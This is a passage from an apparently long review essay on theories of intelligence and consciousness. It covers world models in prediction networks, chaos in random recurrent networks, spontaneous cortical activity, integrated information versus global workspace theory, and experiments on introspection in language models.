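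A network given 100 positions can fit an ellipse instead, which gave better long-range predictions because it is less sensitive to noise. Next-step prediction therefore led to a compact model of the data, but the model was Kepler's rather than Newton's. Liu and colleagues obtained Newton's by limiting the network to two positions, a choice that already reflects knowledge of Newtonian mechanics. Their simulations were also simpler, and they measured what one can read from the network, not whether the network applies the law to a new task.

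The two models would predict different orbits if something hit the planet. Newton's law would still hold, and two positions after the collision would be enough to continue the orbit. An ellipse fitted to all the earlier positions would be wrong. As with the barometer, the two models agree on everything in the record but disagree about an intervention. Liu and colleagues suspect that only a network with the force-based model would work in situations far outside its training data.

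Vafa and colleagues also gave the language models o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's trajectory and ten values of the force, and asked for the remaining values. The answers were mostly poor, but they did not tell the models that the numbers were forces, and newer models have since replaced all three.

### Huang's verdict in late 2026

Huang writes that language models have a strong command of language but a weak ability to use it to reason about the world. The claim about reasoning is out of date. By late 2026, AI models had proved major open problems in mathematics, and they could not have copied these proofs from their training data because the problems were still open.

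These proofs do not refute the second step of Huang's argument. A mathematical proof depends only on its axioms and definitions, so no hidden common cause can mislead the person or model that writes it. Someone who has proved a famous conjecture still cannot tell from the barometer table whether the needle causes storms. The proofs also do not show that next-token prediction is enough for reasoning, because developers also train such models with reinforcement learning and let them run programs and see the results.

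Huang's third step fails as a general claim, because the Othello network formed a usable model of its small world, and Lampinen and colleagues' agent learned to discover causes it had never seen. The Othello network was also an ordinary stack of identical layers, which counts against Huang's suggestion that a mental model requires a network of many different specialised modules. The orbit experiments support a narrower version of that step, that accurate prediction does not guarantee the particular model a scientist would want.

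The fourth step does not follow even if the third is true, because false statements can have another cause. Suppose 70% of the texts that answer a question get it wrong. A perfect predictor of those texts would answer wrongly 70% of the time, however well it modelled the facts, because its task is to predict what people write. False output is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the relevant knowledge. A better test would use questions that most training texts answer wrongly, and compare the model's confidence in each answer with how often the model is right.

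## Spontaneous activity in random recurrent networks and in the brain

A language model computes nothing until it receives a prompt, but a brain stays active even in darkness and silence. *Eight challenges in developing theory of intelligence* relates this spontaneous activity to an internal model of the outside world, which the brain is thought to learn. If that is right, neuroscientists could find out what a brain expects by recording its activity when there is no stimulus. But a network with random connections can also be active without input, even though it has learned nothing.

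### Ferrets in the dark

An image usually has several possible interpretations. Orbán, Berkes and colleagues (2016), in *Neural Variability and Sampling-Based Probabilistic Representations in the Visual Cortex*, propose that the visual cortex represents this uncertainty by moving from one interpretation to another. Each pattern of activity is a guess about the scene, and it occurs as often as the guess is probable. In the dark, the guesses come from prior expectations alone. If these expectations are accurate, spontaneous activity must match the average activity during natural scenes, because

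Σ P(image) P(features | image) = P(features),

where the sum runs over all images.

Suppose that 30% of scenes contain a certain edge, and that a bright streak appears in 90% of the scenes with the edge and 10% of the others. A neuron that represents the edge should be active 79% of the time when there is a streak and 5% of the time when there isn't. Its activity should average 30% over all scenes, the same as in the dark. If the brain wrongly expected the edge in half of all scenes, the neuron would be active 50% of the time in the dark but only 37% of the time during natural scenes, a gap that learning should close.

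Berkes, Orbán and colleagues (2011), in *Spontaneous cortical activity reveals hallmarks of an optimal internal model*, tested this prediction on 16 awake ferrets in four age groups. They recorded from the primary visual cortex with 16 electrodes while the animals watched a film or sat in darkness. In each 2-millisecond interval, they noted which electrodes picked up activity, which gives 65,536 possible patterns. They then compared how often each pattern occurred in the two conditions, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence

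D(P‖Q) = Σ P(pattern) log₂ [P(pattern)/Q(pattern)],

which is zero if the two distributions are identical. The divergence between film and darkness fell with age. Drifting gratings and random noise evoked activity that differed more from spontaneous activity than the film's did.

Okun, Yger and Harris (2013), in *How (not) to assess the importance of correlations*, defend a simpler explanation, that neurons across the whole population become more and less active together. They had earlier replaced recordings from rats and cats with artificial ones that kept each neuron's firing rate and the distribution of the number of neurons active at once, but were otherwise random. The artificial spontaneous and evoked recordings differed by about as much as the real ones.

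The ferret team replied in a comment with the same title (Fiser, Lengyel and colleagues, 2013) that if two recordings match in every detail, their randomised versions will match too. They instead compared randomised spontaneous activity with real activity during the film. The divergence between the two did not fall significantly with age, so the match in adults must depend on more specific relations between neurons.

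Okun and colleagues accepted that result but argued that the relations need not come from learning. They had simulated a network with random connections and no learning. Its spontaneous and input-driven activity diverged by 45 bits per second, and by 74 when they randomised the spontaneous activity. The same connections shape both kinds of activity, which is enough to make them similar. Fiser and colleagues replied that a random network gives no reason to expect a closer match for natural scenes than for gratings.

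The best evidence on this question comes from ferrets whose eyelids were kept sewn shut until the recording. Their spontaneous and evoked activity also became more similar with age, but in the oldest group the two matched less closely than in animals that could see. Much of the match therefore seems to develop without normal vision, and visual experience adds to it late.

### Chaos from random connections

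Sompolinsky, Crisanti and Sommers (1988), in *Chaos in random neural networks*, solved a simpler random network. Its N neurons follow

dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ tanh(xⱼ),

where xᵢ is the input current of neuron i and tanh(xᵢ) its activity. The weights Jᵢⱼ are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance g²/N. Dividing by N keeps the total input to a neuron about the same size however large the network is, so g alone sets the strength of the connections.

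If all the neurons are silent, they stay silent. To test whether a small disturbance dies away, we can replace tanh(x) with x, which is accurate when x is small. The disturbance then changes as e^((μ−1)t) along a direction that the weight matrix multiplies by μ, so it grows if the real part of μ is above 1. The values of μ are the eigenvalues of the matrix, and in a large network they fill a disk of radius g around zero in the complex plane. If g is below 1, the whole disk lies to the left of 1, and every small disturbance dies away. If g is 1.2, about 4% of the disk lies to the right of 1, so activity in a network of 1,000 neurons grows along about 40 directions.

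The growth stops when the neurons saturate, but the activity does not have to come to rest. Crisanti and Sompolinsky (2018), in *Path Integral Approach to Random Neural Networks*, explain that because the weights are asymmetric, this network lacks the energy that makes Hopfield's network settle into an attractor. Each neuron adds up many nearly independent inputs, and their sum behaves like random noise. The statistics of this noise have to agree with those of the activity it causes:

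average of noise(t) · noise(t + τ) = g² × average of tanh(x(t)) · tanh(x(t + τ)).

For g below 1, the only solution is silence. For g above 1, the network has a solution in which the correlations fade as the delay τ grows. Two almost identical states move apart exponentially, which is the definition of chaos. Their rate of separation, the largest Lyapunov exponent, rises gradually from zero as g passes 1.

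This gradual onset depends on the shape of tanh, which is steepest at zero. Pazó (2024) shows in *Discontinuous transition to chaos in a canonical random neural network* that chaos appears abruptly, with an exponent well above zero, if the neurons' response is less steep at zero than on either side.

A network has as many Lyapunov exponents as neurons, one for each independent direction in which states can separate or converge. Sompolinsky and his co-authors left calculating all of them as an open problem. Clark (2026), in *Lyapunov spectrum of random neural networks*, solved it for large networks with the help of AI models. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, produced the first derivation in 100 minutes. The dimension of the set of states that the network visits can be estimated from the exponents by finding where expansion and contraction balance. For example, exponents of 0.2, 0 and −0.5 give an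 estimate of 2 + 0.2/0.5 = 2.4. For the random network, the dimension grows in proportion to the number of neurons, N, but stays below about N/10, even when the connections are strong. The activity of an untrained network of 1,000 neurons therefore has fewer than about 100 dimensions.

### Response at the edge of chaos

Qiu and Huang (2024), in *An optimization-based equilibrium measure describes non-equilibrium steady state dynamics*, found a way to use the physics of equilibrium on this network although it has no true energy. They define a substitute,

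E(x) = ½ Σᵢ (−xᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ tanh(xⱼ))²,

which is half the squared speed of the activity and is zero wherever the activity would stand still. They then treat the network as a physical system that occupies a state with probability proportional to e^(−E/T), and lower the temperature T towards zero. One order parameter measures the level of activity, which rises smoothly from zero at the transition. Another measures the response to a small input, which peaks there.

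Qiu and Huang also let the two weights between a pair of neurons be correlated, with correlation γ, which moves the transition to g = 1/(1 + γ). In the silent phase, their equations for R, the average neuron's response to a small constant input of its own, reduce to

R = 1 + γg²R².

The last term is feedback from the neuron to itself through other neurons. With γ = 0.5, R is 1.17 at g = 0.5 and reaches 1.5 at the transition. Beyond the transition, R falls because neurons begin to saturate. With independent weights (γ = 0), the feedback averages out, so R stays at 1 up to the transition and falls afterwards. The average response therefore has a corner instead of a peak. The network still responds much more strongly to inputs along particular directions. For example, an input along a direction with eigenvalue 0.95 has 20 times its direct effect.

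Qiu and Huang conclude that a network at the edge of chaos is especially responsive, and suggest that this peak in responsiveness is a necessary condition for consciousness. However, their method is limited because it relies on states with zero energy. A chaotic network never stands still, so it does not pass through those states. As Qiu and Huang acknowledge, the method also leaves out how activity changes over time.

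### When fluctuations predict responses

In a system at equilibrium, one can predict the response to a small push without pushing. Take a single variable x that returns to zero at rate k while noise of temperature T disturbs it. Its variance is T/k, and a small constant input shifts its average by 1/k times the input. So

response = variance/T.

This is a simple case of the fluctuation-dissipation theorem. A weaker pull back to zero makes the fluctuations and the response larger by the same factor. If brains obeyed the theorem, we could predict how they respond to weak stimuli from recordings of their spontaneous activity alone.

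The theorem fails when connections are asymmetric. Suppose that neuron 2 excites neuron 1 with strength 2, while neuron 1 inhibits neuron 2 with the same strength:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + 2x₂ + noise,
dx₂/dt = −x₂ − 2x₁ + noise.

Each variable has variance T, and the two are uncorrelated at any one moment, as they would be without the connections. Under the theorem, a unit input to neuron 1 would therefore raise x₁ by 1 and leave x₂ unchanged, but x₁ rises by only 0.2 and x₂ falls by 0.4. *Eight challenges in developing theory of intelligence* suggests using the size of such violations to measure how far a brain is from equilibrium. This requires stimulating the brain as well as recording from it. The relation between fluctuation and response that Qiu and Huang derive does not remove the need for stimulation, because it describes their substitute system, whose temperature has no counterpart in a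 recording.

### What learning adds

Neuroscientists often find that the activity of many neurons varies mainly along a few directions. Learning can produce this by adding structure to random weights. For example, a random network with g = 0.5 would fall silent on its own. If Hopfield's rule stores one pattern in it at 1.5 times the usual strength, most eigenvalues stay within the disk of radius 0.5, but one lies near 1.5. Small disturbances then grow only along the stored pattern.

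In a brain, the weights also keep changing while the neurons are active. Clark and Abbott (2023), in *Theory of Coupled Neuronal-Synaptic Dynamics*, add a changing part Aᵢⱼ to each random weight:

p dAᵢⱼ/dt = −Aᵢⱼ + (k/N) tanh(xᵢ) tanh(xⱼ).

If k is positive, the rule is Hebbian, and p sets how slowly the changes fade. In a network of 10,000 neurons with g and k near 1, a typical random weight is about 0.01, while the changing part is at most about 0.0001, which an experimenter measuring single synapses could easily miss. But the changes all favour the network's recent states, so their effects add up over thousands of synapses, while the effects of the random weights largely cancel.

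Hebbian changes pull the activity back towards its recent past and slow it down. If they are strong enough, they can sustain chaos even when g is below 1. When k is negative, the changes are anti-Hebbian, and activity speeds up and partly oscillates. Clark and Abbott also found a phase they call freezable chaos, in which the neurons settle close to their current state and stay there if the synapses suddenly stop changing. When the synapses start changing again, the chaos resumes. A brain could use this to hold any momentary state in working memory, without months of training to form an attractor for it.

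In this model, the synapses adjust to whatever activity the network happens to produce, so they do not learn about the world. Predictive learning rules can let them learn from the environment. In *Predictive learning rules generate a cortical-like replay of probabilistic sensory experiences*, every neuron in a spiking network adjusts its synapses to reduce the mismatch between the activity that stimuli evoke and the activity that the network generates itself. The network then spontaneously reactivates the group of cells for each stimulus with the probability at which that stimulus occurred. Asabuki and Clopath (2025), in *Embedding stochastic dynamics of the environment in spontaneous activity by prediction-based plasticity*, propose a pair of rules, for excitatory and inhibitory synapses, that are meant to also capture how one experience follows another. Such models provide a mechanism,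 missing from the sampling theory, by which spontaneous activity could come to match natural scenes.

### What recordings have tested

Tests of the prediction that spontaneous and evoked activity match have had mixed results since the ferret study. *Spontaneous and evoked activity patterns diverge over development* found the opposite trend in the zebrafish tectum, a visual area of the midbrain. *Visually Evoked Spiking Evolves While Spontaneous Ongoing Dynamics Persist* found that the two kinds of activity occupied different parts of the space of possible states in eight adult ferrets. Neither study used natural scenes. The zebrafish saw spots, and the ferrets saw bars that appeared suddenly at full contrast. The sampling theory predicts a match only for the average over the scenes to which an animal has adapted, so these results limit how far the match extends but don't refute the theory.

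*Universal coarse to fine transition across the developing neocortex* (2025) reports that spontaneous activity in young ferrets starts out strongly correlated and low-dimensional, then becomes higher-dimensional with age, in association areas as well as sensory ones. A model in which neurons increasingly inhibit their more distant neighbours reproduces the change. These recordings count against the idea that development simply confines activity to fewer dimensions.

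The newest results on the random network itself are still untested in brains. Clark checked the Lyapunov exponents, which measure how fast small disturbances grow or shrink, against simulations of 4,096 neurons. In a simulation, one can calculate these rates for any small disturbance, but nobody can restart a brain from two nearly identical states to see how fast they separate.

### Different mechanisms with similar activity

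Even a good match between a model and a recording may not identify the mechanism. Clark cites a proof that the chaotic random network has the same covariances between neurons as a linear network with the same connections and independent noise in each neuron. The linear network is stable, and its activity would die out without the noise. Any measure of dimension based on these covariances therefore gives the same value for both networks.

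The evidence for sampling is ambiguous in a similar way. *Where's the Noise?* describes a network that learns sequences of inputs and has no randomness in its dynamics. As in the ferrets, its spontaneous activity comes to resemble its evoked activity. The growing match is therefore consistent with random sampling from an internal model but does not require it.

Signs that a brain is near a critical point may come from the animal's movements rather than its circuits. One such sign is scale-free activity, which has no typical size or duration. *Scale-free behavioral dynamics directly linked with scale-free cortical dynamics* analysed more than 10,000 neurons at a time in the visual cortex of awake mice and linked their scale-free activity to scale-free movements. An animal in the dark still runs and moves its whiskers, so its "spontaneous" activity partly reflects its behaviour. To reduce this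 problem, *Sleep reveals dynamics integrating and segregating movement and stimulus representations in V1* recorded from mice during non-REM sleep.

Interventions could distinguish between models that recordings alone cannot. The effects of a small, brief stimulation should fade in the stable linear network but grow in the chaotic one. To test whether spontaneous activity reflects learning, researchers could raise animals in surroundings with unusual statistics, such as far more vertical edges than horizontal ones. If the brain learns predictively, the animals' spontaneous activity should come to match those surroundings better than it matches ordinary scenes. There is no reason to expect this from a random network.

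## Subjective experience: small-system measures and tests on the brain

*Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems* (Balduzzi and Tononi, 2008) gives four examples of what a theory of consciousness has to explain. The brain is still spontaneously active under general anaesthesia, but the patient usually experiences nothing. Neurons in the cortex and thalamus fire about as much early in the night, when consciousness fades, as during quiet waking. They fire even more strongly in generalised epileptic seizures, yet consciousness is lost or much reduced. The cerebellum has more neurons than the cortex and thalamus but is not essential for consciousness.

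The examples concern the difference between conscious and unconscious states. A theory also has to explain the separate ability to monitor and report what is in one's mind. *A scoping review for building a criticality-based conceptual framework of altered states* (2023) notes that some unresponsive patients are conscious and that behavioural tests often fail to detect it. The last problem in *Eight challenges in developing theory of intelligence* involves both the difference between these states and the ability to monitor and report, but its core is the harder question of why being conscious feels like anything.

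### What a mechanism might leave unexplained

A mechanistic theory shows how parts produce a behaviour. For example, the pressure of a gas is the force per unit area that it exerts on its container, so physicists fully explained pressure when they derived that force from the motion of molecules. A theory of neural circuits could in principle explain being awake or reporting a pain in the same way, since these are also things a system does. But a complete account of how an injury leads to a cry, a report and a lasting memory does not seem to imply that the injury hurts. In 1995, the philosopher David Chalmers called the problem of explaining such experience the hard problem of consciousness.

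Some philosophers deny that there is a gap. Daniel Dennett argued that the brain produces people's conviction that something is left over, and that a theory explaining this conviction would have nothing more to explain. If so, explaining subjective experience would mean explaining how the brain monitors itself, which small models could help with. Critics reply that if a pain seems to hurt, it does hurt.

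Others accept that pain hurts but hold that the gap between feelings and brain processes is only in our concepts. They think the feeling is a brain process, just as water is H₂O, and that we have two independent concepts of the same thing. The comparison is imperfect, because chemists can explain from the molecules why water is liquid at room temperature, while nobody can derive a feeling from a description of neurons. Defenders answer that we should not expect such a derivation if the two concepts are independent.

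### Two theories that start from the top

The brain runs many specialised processes unconsciously and in parallel. According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain amplifies it and broadcasts it to many of these processes at once, so that the person can remember it, reason about it and report it. Supporters call the sudden amplification ignition and expect it to involve the prefrontal cortex in particular.

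Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004, starts from experience. In *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023) begin with properties they consider true of every conceivable experience: it exists for the one who has it, is specific, is a single whole, has definite limits and has structure. They turn each property into a requirement on how the parts of a physical system affect one another, then identify the experience with the resulting structure of causes and effects. In *Integrated information theory*, Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) describe starting from experience in this way as addressing the hard problem backwards. The theory assumes that the experience and the structure are identical, which Albantakis and colleagues defend as a good explanation, so it does not derive experience from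 anything more basic.

Huang calls both theories top-down because neither builds up from the interactions of neurons. Workspace theory starts with a function and the other theory with the properties of experience, and their proponents then look for something in the brain that fits. The label doesn't quite fit workspace theory, since Stanislas Dehaene and others simulated ignition in a network of model neurons as early as 2003, although they had built the long-range connections of a workspace into that network.

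### Two nodes that copy each other

Integrated information theory defines a quantity that one can calculate for a toy model. In one such model, two nodes are each 0 or 1, and each copies the other's previous state at every step. If the pair is now in state (1, 0), it must have been in state (0, 1) one step earlier. Without knowing the present state, an observer would consider all four past states equally likely, so the present state provides log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information about the past. Each node's present state provides no information about that node's own previous state, because it was copied from the other node. Balduzzi and Tononi's version of the theory counts the information that the whole provides about its past beyond what the parts provide about their own, so the pair has 2 bits of integrated information.

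A related measure, which Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a unified taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition*, examine in detail, averages over all states:

Φ = I(X_t; X_{t+1}) − Σᵢ I(Xᵢ,t; Xᵢ,t+1),

where I is mutual information, X is the state of the whole system and Xᵢ the state of node i. Some simple pairs give these values, in bits:

| Pair of nodes | Whole | Each node alone | Φ |
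|---|---|---|---|
| Each copies the other | 2 | 0 and 0 | 2 |
| Each keeps its own state | 2 | 1 and 1 | 0 |
| The second copies the first, which is random | 1 | 0 and 0 | 1 |
| Both always hold the same value and keep it | 1 | 1 and 1 | −1 |

The second row shows why information alone is not enough. Likewise, a camera chip with a million separate photodiodes has 2^1,000,000 possible states but integrates nothing, because cutting it into single photodiodes would not change what it does. The value in the last row is negative because the formula subtracts the one shared bit twice. Balduzzi and Tononi's version cannot be negative.

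Different kinds of interaction can produce the same positive Φ. It is 1 bit when one node copies the other, and also when one node becomes 1 whenever the two nodes differed and the other node is random. Copying moves a bit from one node to the other, while in the second case the bit depends on the relation between the nodes and neither carries it alone. Mediano and colleagues found that different measures of integration respond to different combinations of such effects, which explains why they often give different results for the same system.

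Balduzzi and Tononi also studied networks of up to about a dozen units that fire when they receive at least two signals. Integrated information was low when almost none or almost all of the units were active and highest in between. The low value when almost all units are active fits the loss of consciousness in seizures. Integrated information was also low in a Hopfield network that had settled into an attractor, meaning that it had perfectly recalled a stored memory.

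The current version of the theory also considers the effect of the present state on the next one. The measure in *System Integrated Information* (2023) cuts connections in one direction at a time, and a system is integrated only if every part both affects the rest and is affected by it. One-way copying therefore scores zero instead of 1 bit. If candidate systems overlap, only the one with the highest score is conscious. The causes and effects that each subset of that system specifies, together with their overlaps, form a structure that is supposed to determine what the experience is like. The sum of their integrated information, now called Φ, is supposed to determine how much consciousness there is. *Intrinsic Cause–Effect Power* (2026) revises the measure again.

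The added detail has made the theory harder to apply. *Integrated information as a common signature of dynamical and information-processing complexity* (2021) notes that later versions work only for small discrete systems. Barrett and colleagues argue that Φ is not even defined for a brain. Its formulas require the probability of each next state given only the present one. In the usual models of brain activity, the next state also depends on earlier ones, so these probabilities are not unique.

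Researchers therefore measure proxies. The most successful is the perturbational complexity index. To compute it, they stimulate the cortex with a magnetic pulse and measure how varied the electrical response is. In deep sleep and under anaesthesia, the response is stereotyped and stays near the site of the pulse, whereas in waking people it spreads and is more varied. Doctors have used the index to assess patients with brain injuries. The index can distinguish conscious from unconscious states, but Barrett and colleagues note that it does not test the specific claims of integrated information theory and that workspace theory can arguably explain the results too.

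### Grids and unfolded networks

In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected that very simple systems can have enormous Φ. In a flat grid of logic gates, each connected to its neighbours, Φ grows without limit as the grid gets larger, even when all the gates are inactive. The theory therefore implies that a large enough grid would be more conscious than any person.

Barrett and colleagues reply that a high Φ need not mean a rich experience. According to the theory's account of space, the grid would experience only an empty, unchanging expanse. They propose describing consciousness by several quantities, including how much its contents vary over time, and the inactive grid would score high on only one. This makes the conclusion less absurd, but they still accept that the grid is conscious, and they give up Φ as the measure of how conscious a system is.

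Adrien Doerig and others published a more general objection, the unfolding argument, in 2019. For any network with feedback, a larger network without feedback can produce the same outputs over a limited time. To unfold the two copying nodes, one would build a new pair for every time step and have each node copy the opposite node of the previous pair. The new pairs go through the same states in order, but no node affects an earlier one, so under the current theory the whole chain has zero integrated information. In principle, one could unfold a brain in the same way, and the unfolded system would give the same reports. Experiments on consciousness depend on what people report or do, so no experiment could show that the brain is conscious and its unfolded copy is not. Doerig and colleagues concluded that theories of this kind are either false or untestable.

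Supporters of integrated information theory reply that this objection assumes that only inputs and outputs matter, which they deny. They want to test the theory on people, whose reports we have good reason to trust, and then, as Albantakis and colleagues put it, extrapolate to beings different from ourselves. Scientists often extrapolate in this way, and an unfolded brain would be impossibly large. The reply is convincing for tests on people but weaker for machines, because every successful test on a brain would equally support a theory in which the function matters and the feedback is just how brains carry it out.

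### An experiment designed by both sides

The largest test of the two theories so far is an adversarial collaboration, in which supporters of both theories and neutral researchers agreed on the experiment, the predictions and what would count as failure. The neutral researchers, part of the Cogitate Consortium, then collected and analysed the data. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

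The study recruited 256 participants. They saw faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes in various orientations for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, and had to spot particular targets. Of these participants, 120 had their brain activity recorded with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) and 102 with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields of active neurons. The other 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls. All the pictures were clearly visible, so a theory's supporters could not blame a failed prediction on faint stimuli.

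| Question | Integrated information theory | Global workspace theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where can researchers read what a person sees? | Best from the back of the cortex: confirmed | Also from the prefrontal cortex: confirmed for category, but not for identity and hardly for orientation |
| How does the brain maintain it? | By activity at the back that lasts as long as the picture: confirmed for category, but not for orientation | By prefrontal bursts when the picture appears and disappears: found only when it appears |
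| Which areas synchronise? | Areas at the back, for as long as the picture lasts: not found | Visual and prefrontal areas, briefly: not found with the agreed measure, but found with another |

In the recordings from inside the skull, a program distinguished faces from objects with over 95% accuracy using activity at the back of the cortex, and with about 70% using prefrontal activity. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pair of bursts. The lasting activity that integrated information theory predicts appeared at only 25 of 657 electrodes at the back.

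Supporters of integrated information theory can point out that only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas, where the theory predicted part of the synchrony. But the MEG recordings, which do not depend on where surgeons placed electrodes, did not show it either. Supporters of workspace theory can argue that people barely notice when a picture irrelevant to their task disappears, so there is little to broadcast. But the experience still changes when the picture disappears, and electrodes in visual areas detected the change.

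The consortium declined to name a winner, and its members acknowledge that either side could give up its claims about particular brain areas and keep the core of its theory. According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026), workspace supporters have since published their own reading of the data, but the more important lesson is about measurement. Several theories make the same predictions about brain areas. For example, some theories that say a perception is conscious only if the brain also represents it at a higher level also predict that the prefrontal cortex supplies visual content. The experiment also did not compare seen pictures with unseen ones, so it tested whether the proposed mechanisms are necessary for experience but not whether any of them is sufficient.

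After the first results became public in 2023, more than 100 researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. Critics object in particular that the theory implies panpsychism, the view that consciousness exists almost everywhere. Barrett and colleagues accept the implication but argue that nearly all of this consciousness would be minimal, and that rival views are also implausible when examined closely. New data may help the debate over brain areas more than the one over panpsychism. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes plans to test both theories in monkeys and mice. Animal experiments can include recordings from single neurons, which the human study lacked.

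### Waking near the edge of chaos

A more bottom-up approach derives waking and unconscious states from a model of the cortex. In *Consciousness is supported by near-critical slow cortical electrodynamics*, Toker, Pappas and colleagues (2022) used an existing model of the average electrical activity of large populations of neurons. They calculated the model's largest Lyapunov exponent, which is positive for chaotic activity, zero at the edge of chaos and negative for periodic activity. They also measured how rich the activity was by how hard it was to compress. A regular rhythm such as 01010101 is easier to compress than most irregular sequences of the same length because it has a shorter description.

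In the model, richness peaked near the edge of chaos. Simulated waking was close to this peak, slightly on the chaotic side. Simulated seizures were periodic, as one might expect, but simulated anaesthesia was strongly chaotic.

Nobody can measure a brain's Lyapunov exponent directly, so Toker and colleagues used a test that estimates how chaotic a system is from a single recording, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the simulations, its results correlated with the true exponent at 0.84. They applied it to recordings of slow electrical activity in the cortex of two macaques and three people under anaesthesia, and of three people during seizures. Compared with waking, activity was more chaotic under anaesthesia and less chaotic during seizures, and it was less rich in both.

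The model also led to a less obvious prediction. LSD is known to make cortical activity richer, so if waking activity is slightly too chaotic for maximum richness, LSD should make it less chaotic. Recordings from 16 volunteers showed a small change in this direction, and it was larger in people who reported a more intense experience (correlation 0.55).

Toker and colleagues also turned the test into an index of closeness to the edge of chaos and applied it to four patients with brain injuries. The index rose in all four as they recovered consciousness. However, the index contains an adjustable number, which weakens this evidence. Toker and colleagues tried 19 values for it on the seizure, anaesthesia and brain-injury recordings, and only one gave a significant difference between conscious and unconscious states after correcting for the number of values tried. They also classed patients as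 unconscious if they did not respond, although some may have been aware. An earlier study, using some of the same recordings, found that brain activity in macaques was more stable under anaesthesia, but it defined stability differently and assumed that the activity was linear.

A follow-up, *Criticality supports cross-frequency cortical-thalamic information transfer during conscious states* (2024), extended the approach to the thalamus, which relays signals to and within the cortex. *Advances in local field potential research in prolonged disorders of consciousness* (2026) reports that activity closer to the edge of chaos was associated with stronger information transfer between the thalamus and cortex. Nobody had yet tested this directly in thalamic recordings from patients with prolonged disorders of consciousness.

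Huang cites the 2022 results to support his view that a peak in responsiveness, like the one he and Qiu found in random networks, is necessary for consciousness. Toker and colleagues, however, measured the richness of ongoing activity, not its response to an input.

If being near a critical point were sufficient for consciousness, consciousness would be far more common than most people believe. *Differential effects of propofol and ketamine on critical brain dynamics* (2020) lists signs of critical dynamics in leeches, turtles and cultures of rat brain cells. Toker and colleagues cite artificial networks that process information best at the edge of chaos, and a single adjustment to the strength of its connections can bring a random network to that edge.

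Being near the edge of chaos has not been shown to be necessary either. In Toker and colleagues' model, some periodic states were also rich, and *From structure to experience* (2026) notes that few studies have examined the effect of psychedelics. Anaesthetics change more in the brain than how chaotic it is. To isolate the effect of chaos, researchers would have to move the cortex back towards the edge of chaos while the drug was still acting and see whether the person woke up.

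### Indicators and introspection in AI systems

In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and others derived 14 indicator properties from workspace theory and several other theories of consciousness, and used them to assess AI systems. One indicator is a workspace with limited capacity that broadcasts its contents to many specialised modules. They found no strong candidate for consciousness among the systems of the time, but no obvious technical barrier to building a system with many of the indicators. Butlin and others developed the method further in 2025. An indicator should raise or lower our confidence that a system is conscious, but no single indicator is conclusive.

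The method assumes that running the right computations is enough for consciousness. Integrated information theory rejects this, so Butlin and colleagues left the theory out. In that theory, Φ depends on the physical machine, so the same program could run on one computer that is conscious and another that is not. The method is also only as reliable as the theories behind it. The Cogitate results count against a particular role for the prefrontal cortex but leave open whether global broadcasting matters, so they are of limited use in choosing indicators for machines without a cortex.

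A language model learns from text in which people describe their experiences, so it could produce similar self-reports without having any experiences. A better test is whether a report depends on the internal state it describes. In 2025 Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, added the activity pattern for a particular concept to the internal activity of several Claude models and asked whether they noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, detecting and naming the concept about 20% of the time. It did not report an injected thought when Lindsey had injected nothing.

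In 2024, Felix Binder and others had tested this differently, by fine-tuning language models to predict their own answers to hypothetical questions. Each model predicted its own answers better than a different model trained on the same record of its behaviour. This suggests that a model has some information about itself that is not available from its past answers. Both experiments are evidence that models have a limited ability to monitor their internal states, and newer models may be better at it. They are evidence of subjective experience only if, as Dennett thought, there is nothing to explain about experience beyond self-monitoring and the beliefs it produces.

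Others believe that consciousness needs a living body. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that the brain's most basic task is to keep the body alive and that feelings arise from this regulation. A computer program has no metabolism to maintain. Critics ask which property of life is essential. If it is self-regulation, engineers could presumably build a machine that regulates itself, and if it is the material, proponents have to explain what that material contributes.

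Barrett and colleagues suggest a possible answer to the question about material, which is to reformulate integrated information theory in terms of continuous fields. The brain's electromagnetic field would be the basis of consciousness, and neurons would give that field its complex form. A digital simulation of the same neurons would produce a different field in its chips, so it might lack the experience even if it behaved identically. Nobody has yet written the formulas for such a theory. It would also face the problem that Doerig and colleagues raised, because a perfect simulation would give the same reports as the brain.

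## Whether these theories extend to large networks and whole brains

Nobody has derived the behaviour of a complete language model or a complete brain from its parts. For artificial networks, at least, Simon and colleagues argue that pieces of such a theory already exist. They call it learning mechanics, because training moves a network through the space of its possible weights much as forces move an object through physical space. Like statistical mechanics, it would predict aggregate quantities, such as the loss, in typical cases, and would not follow individual weights. They give five lines of evidence:

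1. Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly, including deep linear ones.
2. Networks often become simpler to describe as their width or depth goes to infinity. The distinction between lazy and rich training came out of such limits.
3. Some aggregate quantities follow simple empirical laws.
4. Researchers can work out how training settings, such as the learning rate, should change with the size of a network.
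5. Networks with different designs and training data often end up alike, although the apparent convergence of their representations depends on how one measures it.

The second line suggests that large networks can be easier to analyse than small ones. The gas laws are exact only for infinitely many molecules, but they work well for a litre of air. Many theorists believe that practical networks are likewise noisy, finite approximations to infinite ones. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis and admit that nobody has made it precise. It would be false if finite size had a general benefit that could not be achieved any other way. They also expect learning mechanics to fail for many small or hand-designed networks, so the theory may not cover a toy model, even though it is small.

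### Learning rates that transfer from small models to large ones

A learning rate that suits a small network is often wrong for a large one, and trying many values on a large one is too expensive. *Tensor Programs V* (Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues, 2022) explains the problem with a linear network that has one input, n hidden neurons and one output:

f(x) = (V · U)x.

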